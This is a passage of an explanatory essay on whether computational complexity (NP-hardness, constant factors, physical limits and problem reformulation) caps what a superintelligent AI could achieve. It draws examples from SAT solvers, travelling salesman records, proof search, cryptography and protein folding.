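Small differences also build up within a single long task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) considers a system that completes each step correctly with probability *p* and fails the whole task if it makes one mistake. The system has a 50 per cent chance of finishing a task of ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps. That is 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 per cent. A gain of less than one percentage point per step, which would look negligible on a test of single steps, lets the system complete a task ten times longer with the same chance of success.

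This formula also assumes that errors are independent, and Sinha and colleagues tested whether that holds for real language models. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then fed them words one at a time and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first word. But without room to reason before answering, even the best model in the main experiment had less than a 50 per cent chance of getting through 15 words without a mistake. Accuracy fell as the task went on, and it fell further when the researchers inserted wrong totals into the models' earlier answers. Because mistakes made further mistakes more likely, the formula overstated how far these models would get. Larger models still lasted much longer than smaller ones, and earlier errors did not reduce the accuracy of models that reasoned before answering.

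### Intelligence has no agreed input size

A complexity theorem needs an instance size *n*. In the travelling salesman problem, *n* is the number of cities, but intelligence has no agreed counterpart. Even for a conversation, it isn't clear what *n* would be or how the difficulty of talking well would grow with it. So no theorem shows that intelligence is exponentially hard, or that a mind of a given intelligence can solve problems only up to a given size.

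Adams's main complaint against people who worry about superintelligence is the lack of a technical definition. He is right that a hardness theorem covers every algorithm, so nobody has to define intelligence to apply one to the travelling salesman problem. But his claim that hard problems surround everything an AI system would naturally need to compute is not a theorem. To support it, he would have to say which tasks those are, how large their instances get and how good an answer the system needs.

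The same gap is also a problem for predictions of an intelligence explosion. "Twice as intelligent" has no clear meaning without a scale, and Walsh points out that growth that is exponential on one scale is linear on the logarithm of that scale. There may not be a single scale. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against linear models of intelligence and expect AI systems to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. The economist Robin Hanson writes on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that "intelligence" is not among the best concepts for distinguishing one piece of software from another.

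Adams overstates the point when he writes that no solid mathematical concept corresponds to intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* describes one candidate, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent that serves as a theoretical upper limit on machine intelligence. But AIXI is uncomputable, and its definition ignores how much computation the agent would need, which is what the complexity critics are arguing about.

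## Worst cases, typical cases and good-enough answers

The critics' argument starts from the premise that the tasks that matter are NP-hard or worse. If P ≠ NP, an NP-hardness proof shows that no single algorithm can find the exact answer to every instance in polynomial time. This limit may not affect someone who can accept a slightly worse answer or who only encounters certain kinds of instance. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that the proof also doesn't rule out solving any particular instance. For each instance, a trivial program exists that prints the right answer, though somebody has to find that program.

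*Worst-case hardness* is the hardness of the most difficult instances of each size. *Average-case hardness* is the hardness of typical instances drawn from a stated distribution. The two can differ greatly, even for sorting. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of Quicksort, which picks an item, divides the others into those that come before it and those that come after, and repeats this on both groups. Quicksort takes about 25 million comparisons to sort a million items in random order, but 500 billion if every item it picks happens to be the smallest one left. Programmers use it anyway because this almost never happens by chance. But an attacker who knows how the program picks its items can supply an order that causes the worst case, so good average-case performance is reassuring only if nobody hostile chooses the instances.

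### Satisfiability in industry

Engineers use satisfiability, Cook's original NP-complete problem, to check chips and software. They write a formula that can be true only if the design has a fault, then use a program called a solver to look for values that make it true. *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017) reports that solvers routinely handle real-world formulas with millions of variables. A million variables allow about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ combinations of values.

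Solvers avoid most of these combinations by learning from contradictions. For example, a formula might include the conditions "not *a*, or *b*" and "not *a*, or not *b*". If the solver guesses that *a* is true, the first condition makes *b* true and the second makes it false, so *a* must be false. The solver adds "not *a*" to the formula as a new condition and skips every combination in which *a* is true, which is half of all combinations. Contradictions in real formulas usually involve more variables and rule out a smaller share, but a solver finds many of them.

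Nobody can fully explain why this works so well. The usual suggestion is that industrial formulas have hidden structure. For instance, their variables tend to form clusters with few links between them, and formulas with clearer clusters tend to be faster to solve. But *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) proves that satisfiability remains NP-hard even for formulas with good clusters, and *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (2026) finds that no known measure both describes real-world formulas and guarantees that a solver will be fast on them. The evidence that solvers work well therefore comes from the formulas people have tried, and no theorem guarantees the same success on new ones.

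The basic method is too slow for some formulas. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that it needs exponentially many steps to show that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole when there are only n holes, though this is obvious from counting. Solvers can avoid the exponential growth by detecting that the pigeons are interchangeable, and the winner of the main track at the 2026 SAT Competition included a tool for finding such symmetries.

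The competition results also give the critics some support. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a post by one of the competing research groups, reports that the main-track winner solved 276 formulas with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. The group's own program solved 300 on 32 processor cores in up to 1,000 seconds each, and 301 on 800 cores in up to 200 seconds each. The 800-core run allowed five times as much processor time per formula but solved only one more. Some of that time is lost because 800 cores cannot share the work perfectly, but extra computation still seems to help very little with the remaining formulas.

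### Tours of a million cities

The largest travelling salesman instance solved exactly has 85,900 points and comes from chip design. The University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* dates the computation to 2005/06. In March 2025 a team led from Waterloo and Roskilde solved the largest instance based on a road map, a walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* gives the number of possible tours as roughly a 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes.

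The team never had to list every possible tour. One program looked for good tours by heuristic search, while another proved that no tour could be shorter than a certain length. The second program finds this lower bound by giving each link between two stops a number from 0 to 1. A real tour either uses a link (1) or doesn't (0), but the program also allows fractions. The numbers at each stop must add up to 2, for one arrival and one departure. Every real tour satisfies this rule, so the smallest total the program can get by multiplying each link's length by its number cannot exceed the length of the shortest tour. The program then adds further rules that all real tours satisfy but the current numbers break, and each one can raise the bound. When this stops helping, the program splits the problem in two, for example into the tours that use a certain link and the tours that don't. The best tour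 found is proved to be the shortest once the bound equals its length.

According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, Keld Helsgaun, who wrote the heuristic search program, reported a first tour an hour after he received the data. It was 0.09 per cent longer than the shortest possible tour. The next day he had a tour that turned out to be optimal, but proving this took until March and used about 44 years of processor time.

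For larger instances, researchers have found very good tours but have not proved that they are the shortest. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* tracks a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world. Yuichi Nagata set the current record in October 2025 by cutting 44 metres from a tour of 7.5 million kilometres. A lower bound from 2007 shows that the tour is at most 0.0471 per cent longer than the shortest possible. The university's *Finding a very-close-to-optimal tour through 2,079,471 stars* (2020) reports a tour within 0.00074 per cent of the shortest, and its *1,331,906,450 Stars* reports one within 0.38 per cent.

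A delivery firm would hardly care about a difference of 0.05 per cent, which is smaller than the error in its travel-time estimates. For routing, then, NP-hardness means that proving a tour is the best takes a lot of computation, but it does little to prevent firms from finding good tours.

### Finding proofs

Mathematics is a harder test, because an almost correct proof may be worthless. Checking a fully formal proof is mechanical, since each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule, but finding one is harder. For any consistent axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, no algorithm can tell in every case whether a statement has a proof, so a program that lists possible proofs may run forever. Weaker systems can have such an algorithm, but Fischer and Rabin showed how much computation it can require.

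Dean and Naibo build their argument on these results. They hold that finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and that the complexity of deciding whether a statement is provable accurately measures how hard it is to find them. Because that complexity is very high, no machine that people could build would be able to decide arbitrary statements in practice, so they expect open questions to stay difficult.

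The weak point is the word "arbitrary", because mathematicians don't pick statements at random. They work on ones that seem interesting and connect to what they already know, and these might or might not be much easier than the worst case. Dean and Naibo consider this a serious objection. They accept that it would matter a good deal if computers had already settled a longstanding open question, but in 2024 they knew of no high-profile case.

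They did have results like the one on Pythagorean triples, whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with a² + b² = c². The problem is whether you can colour the numbers from 1 to n red and blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule and colleagues used a satisfiability solver to show that this is possible up to 7,824 and impossible from 7,825 on. The formula for 7,825 had 3,745 variables, and the proof filled 200 terabytes. This is one of the three results that Dean and Naibo attribute to brute force. A search could settle the problem by reaching a number at which the colouring fails. Checking numbers one by one could refute Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but could never prove it. A program that searches through *proofs* could still find a proof of the conjecture if one exists, because any proof is finite.

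Newer systems do much more than colour numbers. The research institute Epoch AI tests AI systems on FrontierMath, a collection of difficult problems whose hardest level is Tier 4. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected Tier 4 set. In July 2025, the best score on the original set was about 5 per cent. The people who wrote these problems know the answers, but the FrontierMath Erdős run used open problems. Astra solved only 2 of those 68 problems within a fixed budget.

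When a problem has a known answer, somebody has already found a proof, whereas an open problem may have no proof of manageable length. The low score on open problems is therefore roughly what Dean and Naibo would expect. It gives little support to doubts about superintelligence, though, because mathematicians had not solved any of the 68 problems. A run with a fixed budget also measures only what a model can do within that budget, not the most it can do.

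OpenAI has since claimed much more. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) describes manuscripts released on 6 October, many with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They include a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one special class of objects. The same model produced the result on the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI claimed in September. Dean and Naibo give that problem as an example of a high-profile open question. OpenAI warns that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors. If the important results hold up, Dean and Naibo's theorems will still be true of arbitrary statements, but it will be hard to argue that they show how difficult the questions mathematicians actually ask are.

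### Where heuristics fail

Theorems support Walsh's claim that heuristics have fundamental limits too. In some formulas, every condition links three different variables and fails only if all three of its parts come out wrong. Choosing each variable's value by a coin toss therefore satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a noticeably larger fraction for the worst formulas, even when all their conditions can be satisfied at once.

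Håstad's theorem is still about worst cases. Cryptographers need problems that are hard on average, because a cipher is useless if only a few of its keys are hard to find. The basic problem of this kind is reversing a *one-way function*, a function f that is quick to compute but hard to reverse. More exactly, if somebody picks a random input x of n bits and publishes f(x), any polynomial-time algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that gives the same output. "Negligible" means that, for every fixed k, the chance is smaller than 1/nᵏ once n is large enough. Multiplication is the standard candidate. Multiplying two random 200-digit primes by the school method takes about 40,000 single-digit multiplications, but nobody can recover the primes from the product with present equipment.

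No one has proved that one-way functions exist. Their existence would imply that P ≠ NP, but the reverse is not known, because P ≠ NP is compatible with every problem in NP being easy on typical instances. The evidence is that very capable people with strong motives have attacked the best candidates for decades and failed. If they are right, there are tasks on which no heuristic helps, and a superintelligence would do no better than guess. (How much protection encryption would give anyone is a separate matter.)

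Finding problems like this takes work, and not every NP-hard problem qualifies. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman proposed a cipher based on the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete. Adi Shamir broke it four years later by exploiting structure in the instances it used. Cryptographers try to remove all such structure. Nobody removes it from delivery routing or chip design problems, which is a reason to expect those problems to be easier but doesn't prove that they are.

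### The bias in the record

The successes described above are a biased sample of hard problems, because engineers give solvers the problems that solvers can handle and may never write down the others. Suppose solvers can handle 100 out of 1,000 useful problems, and engineers attempt only the 120 most promising, which include all 100. They will report a success rate of 83 per cent, although solvers can handle only 10 per cent of the useful problems.

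The size of a problem is also a poor guide to how hard it is to solve. The tour of 81,998 Korean bars took about 44 years of processor time, while an earlier tour of 49,687 British pubs took about 250 years. The Waterloo team had changed its methods in between, but it asks whether it was "just lucky" with the Korean map and cannot run enough trials to find out.

A comment on *10 quick takes about AGI* cites a different kind of success, the design of modern processors, but only as weak evidence. Before it happened, people might well have guessed that designing one would take an impossible amount of trial and error. This evidence has the same bias, because nobody knows how many equally valuable designs people have missed.

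Selection can also make problems look harder than they are. A list of open mathematical problems contains only those that mathematicians have failed to solve so far, so 2 out of 68 probably understates how well Astra would do on ordinary research questions. The organisers of a 2026 contest for a related type of solver deliberately limited the number of easy instances, because programs had solved many of the previous year's almost immediately. CRIL's *Benchmarks selection* explains that "easy" is awkward to define because an instance is easy only for a particular algorithm, and the same is true of "hard". An instance that every existing solver fails on may be beyond any possible solver, or it may become solvable once somebody notices a symmetry in it, such as the interchangeable pigeons in a pigeonhole problem.

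## Constant factors and problems of fixed size

Some tasks require a huge search and give no credit for a near miss. On these tasks, the critics have good reason to say that the best agent will solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals. The usual reply is that a limit on both people and machines gives no information about the gap between them.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the best-known statement of this reply, from Aaronson's survey *P ?= NP* (2017). Aaronson writes that the P versus NP question matters a great deal for AI but "says nothing about the differences, or lack thereof, between humans and machines". If P ≠ NP, no ordinary digital computer can solve every NP problem efficiently, and plausibly no brain can either. But to defeat humanity, robots would "merely need to be smarter than us", with heuristics that are imperfect but work better than ours. A proof of P = NP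 would not guarantee a robot uprising either, because it would apply only to creative work whose results a program can check quickly.

The reply assumes that brains have no special way around the limit. *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (Aaronson, 2005) surveyed proposals for solving NP-complete problems by physical means, from soap bubbles and protein folding to quantum computers and time travel. Aaronson did not believe that any of them would work efficiently. His judgement about physics is not a theorem, but it makes an exception for brains look unlikely.

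The reply also gives no support to people who expect machines to be far ahead. It leaves the size of the gap open.

### Big-O at a single size

Big-O notation describes how running time grows with input size, so it gives no information about the time needed at any one size. The theorem that puts chess in EXPTIME applies to n × n boards, with n growing without limit. Ordinary chess has 64 squares and a finite number of positions, so a finite table could list the best move in each. In big-O terms, playing perfect chess therefore takes constant time. Programmers have built such tables for positions with up to seven pieces, but a table for the whole game would need more than 10⁴⁰ entries. Neither the theorem about large boards nor the constant-time result shows how well a person or a program will play.

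Theorists deliberately leave machine speed out of asymptotic results, so these results cannot show how much better one machine is than another.

Suppose a task requires the exact solution of an instance of size 60, the only known algorithm takes 2ⁿ steps, and the answer is useless after two weeks. One agent runs a billion steps a second and its rival runs a million times as many:

| Size | First agent | Rival |
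|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 days | 1 second |
| 60 | 37 years | 19 minutes |
| 70 | 37,000 years | 14 days |
| 100 | 4 × 10¹³ years | 40 million years |

The first agent can solve problems up to size 50 in time, and the rival can solve them up to size 70. Both face the same exponential growth and fail at size 100, but only the rival succeeds at size 60.

The advantage is decisive only for tasks between sizes 51 and 70. If useful tasks were spread evenly over sizes from 1 to 1,000, 2 per cent would fall in this range. Nobody seems to have measured the true share, but it might be much higher, because people have already done many of the easier tasks and tend to compete over those just out of reach.

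Constant factors can even outweigh a difference in growth rate. The school method of multiplying two n × n matrices (tables of numbers) takes about n³ multiplications. The number of steps in the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm grows only as about n^2.376, yet programmers don't use it because it is faster only on matrices too large for modern hardware. If its constant factor were a million times that of the school method (an invented figure), it would become faster at about n = 4 billion, when each matrix would have about 17 billion billion entries. The computer scientist Richard Lipton calls such methods "galactic algorithms".

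Leonid Levin's universal search is a more extreme case. It runs all possible programs side by side and stops when one of them produces a correct solution. If P = NP, some program finds solutions in polynomial time, and so universal search does too. A polynomial-time method for NP-complete problems may therefore already be known. But universal search would spend so much time on the other programs that, as Aaronson notes, it would have no practical use.

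### Where a machine's advantage comes from

Computer chips switch billions of times a second, while neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second. This ratio of around ten million is a poor guide to how much faster a machine would think, because the brain has billions of neurons working at once and a machine may need a very large number of steps for one thought.

Chips designed for one task can add several more orders of magnitude in speed. In 2004 a typical home computer could test a million cipher keys a second, enough to try every 40-bit key in a little under two weeks. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had spent $250,000 on Deep Crack, a machine with custom chips for breaking a 56-bit cipher. Deep Crack tested about 90 billion keys a second and could try every 56-bit key in about nine days, so the custom hardware could search keys 16 bits longer in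 less time.

Memory is another source of constant-factor advantage. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives three to seven digits as the human range for repeating a list backwards. A computer can hold billions of numbers exactly, so it can store intermediate results that a person would have to write down or work out again.

Software is also easy to copy. Branwen estimates that producing a human Go champion requires selecting from millions of children and training for at least 15 years. Once AlphaZero has learned the game, anyone with its files and enough hardware can run another copy.

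Copies of an AI can search in parallel. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the most-used internal platform at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. If the work grows as n³, where n is the size of the problem, 30,000 agents that divided a search perfectly could solve a problem about 31 times as large as one agent could in the same time. If the work grows as 2ⁿ, they could increase n by only about 15.

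These agents' advantage seems to lie more in their number than in their speed. Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If they all came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made roughly one decision every 80 seconds.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 demonstration by Anthropic in which nine agents worked on a research problem in parallel, running experiments and sharing their findings through a common forum. In 800 hours of combined work, they closed 97 per cent of the performance gap the project targeted. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week. The agents worked about ten times as many hours as two people would in a normal working week, so the comparison doesn't show that an agent was better hour for hour. But nine agents running continuously can fit 800 hours of work into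 less than four days.

Comparing a computer with an unaided brain exaggerates the advantage of AI systems over people, because people use computers too. Anyone with the money could have built Deep Crack, and a mathematician can run the same satisfiability solver as an AI system. Fast hardware gives an AI system an advantage over people with computers only in work that they cannot hand over to ordinary software, such as deciding which experiment to run next.

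### Work that cannot be divided

Brute-force search is close to ideal for parallel computing, because a million computers can each check a millionth of the possibilities without using one another's results. Cleverer searches are harder to divide, because they use results from one part of the search to skip work in another. That is one reason the satisfiability solver gained so little from running on 800 cores.

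Some calculations can hardly be divided among computers. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest published a puzzle that required about 80 trillion squarings, each starting from the result of the one before. He expected it to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years on an ordinary processor, and another team took about two months with specialised hardware. Faster chips greatly shortened the work, but using a million computers instead of one would have made little difference. Theorists suspect that some everyday polynomial-time problems, such as finding the output of a large logic circuit, are also hard to speed up by working in parallel, though nobody has proved it.

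Most projects include some work that cannot be divided. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction s of the work has to happen in sequence and N workers share the rest perfectly, the whole job runs 1/(s + (1 − s)/N) times as fast as with one worker. When a tenth of the work is sequential, 30,000 agents are not quite ten times as fast as one, and no number of agents could be more than ten times as fast. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the law already applies at Anthropic, where human code review has become the bottleneck.

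A company can remove that bottleneck by letting AI systems review the code, at some risk. Experiments are harder to speed up. A medical trial that measures survival after five years takes five years, however quickly somebody analyses the results.

### How far brute force can go

A constant-factor speed-up increases the problem size an agent can handle only once. In a 2ⁿ search, a million-fold speed-up adds 20 to that size, and adding another 20 takes another million-fold speed-up. Branwen overlooks this when he argues that hardware and code improvements of several orders of magnitude let an agent increase its input "several times". That is true of many polynomial algorithms, but going from size 50 to size 100 in a 2ⁿ search takes about 10¹⁵ times as much computation.

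An opponent who can choose the size of the problem can easily cancel a constant-factor advantage. In a 1955 letter to the US National Security Agency, Nash conjectured that, for almost all sufficiently complex ciphers, the work needed to compute the key grows exponentially with the key's length. If the only attack is to try every key, a defender can offset a million-fold increase in the attacker's speed by adding 20 bits to the key.

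Physics also limits how large the constant factor can get. Hans-Joachim Bremermann derived a maximum rate of computation for a given mass. A mass m has energy mc², where c is the speed of light, and quantum mechanics limits a system with energy E to processing about E/h bits a second, where h is Planck's constant. The limit per unit of mass is therefore c²/h, or about 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram.

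The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, so a computer of that mass could process about 8 × 10⁷⁴ bits a second. Over the age of the universe, about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, it would process about 3.5 × 10⁹² bits, or roughly 2³⁰⁷. If checking one possibility took only one bit of processing, the computer could exhaustively search problems up to size 307. Real checks take more, but a thousand bits per check would lower the limit only to about 297.

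Nobody knows how to build anything close to such a machine, and energy sets a much lower limit for ordinary computers. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature uses at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each check erases only one bit, these are the largest searches that different resources would allow:

| Resources | Possibilities searched |
|---|---|
| A billion checks a second for 13 days | 2⁵⁰ |
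| A million times that speed for 14 days | 2⁷⁰ |
| The world's electricity for a year, at Landauer's minimum | about 2¹³⁵ |
| The Sun's entire output for a year, at Landauer's minimum | about 2¹⁸¹ |
| An Earth-mass computer at Bremermann's limit for the age of the universe | about 2³⁰⁷ |

A computer that avoids erasing bits could in principle get below Landauer's minimum, but it could not exceed Bremermann's limit. A quantum computer could search faster, because Grover's algorithm finds one item among N possibilities in about √N steps. The same number of steps could then solve a problem of twice the size, but the number of steps needed would still grow exponentially with size.

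With an exhaustive 2ⁿ search, constant factors can therefore decide who succeeds on problems slightly larger than those we can solve now. Replacing an ordinary processor with the Earth-mass computer would raise the largest solvable n by less than 260, and no amount of hardware would be enough for n = 1,000. Better hardware increases the solvable size far more when the algorithm is polynomial. If the work grows as n³, the Earth-mass computer could solve problems up to a size of about 7 × 10³⁰.

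## Changing the problem instead of solving it

People usually want to solve a hard problem for the sake of some other goal, and solving an easier problem may achieve that goal just as well. A warehouse owner wants goods to reach the packing station and doesn't care whether the robot that carries them can recognise a shelf. *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists changing the problem among its replies to the critics' first premise, that the important tasks are NP-hard or worse.

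### Four ways to change a problem

An agent can stick to easy instances. The halting problem has no general solution, but a programmer can guarantee that a program stops by using only loops that repeat a fixed number of times.

Extra information can make a search much smaller. A lock with ten wheels of ten digits has ten billion combinations. If each wheel clicks at the right digit, a thief who can hear the clicks needs at most 100 tries, ten for each wheel. Sensors and experiments can provide this kind of information. Branwen gives the example of a self-driving car, which may be worse than a human driver at interpreting what it sees but can carry LIDAR, a sensor that times the reflections of laser pulses. A reflection that returns after 200 nanoseconds comes from an object 30 metres away, so the car doesn't have to infer the distance from an image.

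A third option is to change the environment. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, so the owner puts barcodes on the floor. The robot can then work out where it is by reading the nearest code instead of interpreting a scene full of shelves and boxes.

Finally, an agent can control a process it cannot predict. Suppose a broomstick is balanced on its end, and any lean doubles every fifth of a second. In ten seconds the lean doubles 50 times, which multiplies it by about 10¹⁵. To predict the top's position to within a centimetre ten seconds ahead, an observer would need to know its starting position to within about a hundredth of the width of a proton. But someone who moves the base every tenth of a second only has to correct an error that has grown by about 40 per cent since the last correction.

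The mathematician John von Neumann hoped to deal with the weather this way. The physicist Freeman Dyson summed up his idea as "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." According to Today in Science History's *Perturbation Quotes*, Dyson was paraphrasing from memory a talk at Princeton around 1950. Von Neumann expected computers to find the unstable regions of the atmosphere, and aircraft to push these regions in the desired direction by releasing smoke to absorb sunlight. He thought weather control would be routine by the 1960s.

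Von Neumann's idea of controlling the weather never worked, because the weather is chaotic. A small push usually sends it down a different path that is just as hard to predict. Someone balancing a broomstick knows which way to move, but a weather controller would have to predict the effect of each push, which is the problem von Neumann wanted to avoid.

### What the protein-folding proofs show

Proteins are chains of 20 common kinds of amino acid. Most chains fold into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Critics of superintelligence use "the protein-folding problem" to mean predicting the shape from the sequence of amino acids. In a follow-up post that Branwen quotes, Naam wrote that "even some important scenarios of protein folding are exponentially difficult".

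If each of 100 amino acids in a protein could take just three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, and trying them all at ten trillion a second would take about 10²⁷ years. Yet many proteins fold in less than a second. Cyrus Levinthal pointed out this puzzle in the 1960s (American Scientist, 1998). Proteins can fold this fast because forces between their parts pull them towards the folded shape, so they don't try shapes at random. As with sorting, a problem can have a huge number of possibilities without being hard.

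The NP-hardness proofs are about simplified models. In the best-known model, every amino acid is either hydrophobic (it avoids water) or hydrophilic (it attracts water). The chain lies on a square grid, with each amino acid at its own grid point, and cannot cross itself. A fold's score is the number of pairs of hydrophobic amino acids that are adjacent on the grid but not in the chain. For example, a chain of four with hydrophobic ends scores zero when it is straight and one when it bends into a square, because the ends are then adjacent.

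Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues (1998) proved in *On the Complexity of Protein Folding* that folding in this model is NP-complete. They showed how to translate another NP-complete problem into it: finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the best fold for every chain in the model.

The proof uses chains that encode networks, so it does not show that the proteins in living things are hard to predict. Those proteins have been through natural selection. If a protein's best shape were very hard to reach, the molecule would often get stuck in another shape, and an organism that depended on it would probably do badly.

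Fast folding also suggests predicting the shape by simulating how the atoms move. With steps of two femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), a fold that takes a millisecond needs 500 billion steps. This takes a lot of computation, and it works only if the calculated forces are accurate enough. But the number of steps depends on how long the protein takes to fold, not on how many shapes it could have taken.

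### What AlphaFold predicts

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, released in 2020, is a neural network that learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that biologists had measured. It predicts a protein's shape without searching through every possible shape or simulating the folding. It also compares the protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other, so pairs that change together are probably close together. Foresight Institute's *from de novo protein design to molecular machine systems* notes that successful predictions generally needed distance information from proteins that had evolved together.

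AlphaFold therefore changes the problem in two ways. It mostly deals with natural proteins, which are a restricted class, and it uses extra information from evolution. Scientific American reports that many structural biologists use AlphaFold 2 routinely and that it has predicted over 200 million structures. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules.

These systems predict the final shape and estimate how reliable each part of the prediction is, but they do not show how the chain folds. Some proteins have no fixed shape or switch between several, and a single predicted structure describes them poorly. Naam's statement may still be true of some sequences, but it gives little reason to think that the structures of the proteins biologists study cannot be predicted.

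### Choosing proteins that fold predictably

Protein designers have an easier task in one respect, because they can choose the sequence. Drexler made this argument in *Molecular engineering* (1981), almost forty years before AlphaFold 2. Random mutations rarely make a protein more stable, and natural selection removes the harmful ones only when the protein becomes too unstable or too often fails to fold. Natural proteins therefore accumulate disruptive changes until they are only just good enough. Drexler wrote that they "are not designed to fold predictably", so it was no surprise that chemists could not yet predict their shapes.

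An engineer designing a protein of 1,000 amino acids can choose from about 10¹³⁰⁰ sequences. Drexler pointed out that even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, there would still be about 10⁶⁰⁰ of them. Nobody could find one by picking sequences at random, so the argument also depends on having a better method. Drexler suggested placing charged groups, hydrophobic groups and chemical cross-links where they would stabilise the intended shape.

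Designers can also look for a sequence whose intended shape has much lower energy than any other, which makes its folding easier to predict. A program whose energy estimate for each shape may be wrong by up to 5 units could pick the wrong shape if the best is only 2 units below the next best, but it will pick the right one if the gap is 20 units.

Top7 was an early success in protein design. PDB-101's *Designer Proteins* explains that Top7's designers started from a fold that nobody had seen in nature and used a computer to find a sequence for it. The protein they made took exactly the shape they had designed. In another project, described by SciTechDaily, researchers ran hundreds of thousands of computer foldings of their candidate sequences. Only about 10 per cent of the sequences had predicted structures that were stable enough, but the researchers could discard the rest before making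 any proteins.

Researchers writing in Nautilus argue that protein design would be almost impossible without a way to predict structures. This is compatible with Drexler's argument, because designers only have to predict the structures of the proteins they design.

### What designers still cannot do reliably

Ai, Arnold and colleagues (2026) write in *Protein engineering* that the field seems to be entering a golden age, but they also list major challenges in designing proteins for a function, screening candidates and bringing products into medical use. *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success* (January 2026) describes laboratory success rates as inconsistent. Designs built from helices tend to work more often than those that are rich in flat sheets or have to perform a function. A design can fail because cells produce too little of it, it clumps together or it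 folds into the wrong shape. The review *Evolution, folding, and design of TIM barrels and related proteins* mentions one design that took a different fold from the intended one.

Some of these difficulties come from the restriction that made design easier. Designers prefer regular shapes, but natural proteins often use small irregularities to function. In *An improved model for prediction of de novo designed proteins* (2025), Orr, Crilly and colleagues made 5,996 stable proteins with irregular shapes and tested deep-learning programs on them. The predictions were systematically biased towards more regular shapes. A designer who needs an irregular protein may therefore have to work outside the class of proteins for which prediction works best.

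### Problems that cannot be exchanged

Sometimes an agent can't choose which problem to solve. A doctor who wants to know whether a mutation has disabled a patient's protein has to work with that patient's sequence, and a drug designer can choose the drug but not the virus it has to act on.

Opponents can deliberately choose hard problems, as cryptographers do, and they may also adapt to whatever the agent tries. However, an attacker can sometimes get encrypted information without solving the mathematical problem behind the cipher. Branwen points to the documents Edward Snowden leaked about the US National Security Agency, which describe the agency planting bugs in computers sent by post and stealing private keys. But these methods require access to the target, which a careful target may prevent.

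Restricting a problem can also leave it just as hard. Crescenzi and colleagues studied chains folded on a flat grid, which allows far fewer folds than a three-dimensional one, yet the problem is still NP-complete.

Only some changes to a problem make it easier, as map colouring shows. Suppose a printer wants to colour the countries on a map so that no two neighbours match. Deciding whether three colours are enough is NP-complete for networks in general, and restricting the problem to maps leaves it NP-complete. But four colours are always enough for a map, and a polynomial-time algorithm can find a suitable colouring. The printer can therefore avoid the hard problem, but only if a fourth ink is available. There is no general method for finding a change that works as well as adding the fourth ink.

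### The cost in time and materials

Experiments and changes to the environment use physical resources. Someone has to pay for the floor markers, and a robot that relies on them can't find its way around a building without them. AlphaFold learned from about half a century of laboratory measurements of protein structures. A brilliant AI system in 1975 would have had few structures to learn from, so it would have had to calculate them from physics or wait for experiments.

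Suppose each protein design has a 1 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, and a laboratory can test 96 designs every four weeks. To have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, it must test 299 designs, which takes four rounds, or 16 weeks. If better software raises the chance to 10 per cent, 29 designs are enough and the work takes four weeks. A perfect designer would need only one design, but the test would still take four weeks.

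Greater intelligence can therefore reduce the number of experiments without shortening the ones that remain. It might also find a faster test, but someone would have to build and check the equipment. A protein intended as a medicine needs more testing even after it folds correctly. David Baker, a protein designer, told Scientific American that "you always have to experimentally test it" before giving the protein to a person.

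People can also reformulate problems, as the history of protein design shows. A superintelligence would gain an advantage only if it found better reformulations than people do or found them sooner, and nobody knows how often it would.

Changing the problem removes a complexity barrier when many answers would serve the goal, the agent is free to choose among them, and it can find and check one with little computation. The program with fixed loops and the map with four colours both meet these conditions. If the easier problem requires new data, equipment or access, the bottleneck becomes physical instead of computational. Critics can fairly say that a superintelligence would still have to wait for experimental results. But the wait depends on how many experiments it needs and how long each one takes, and an agent with more laboratories can run more experiments at once.

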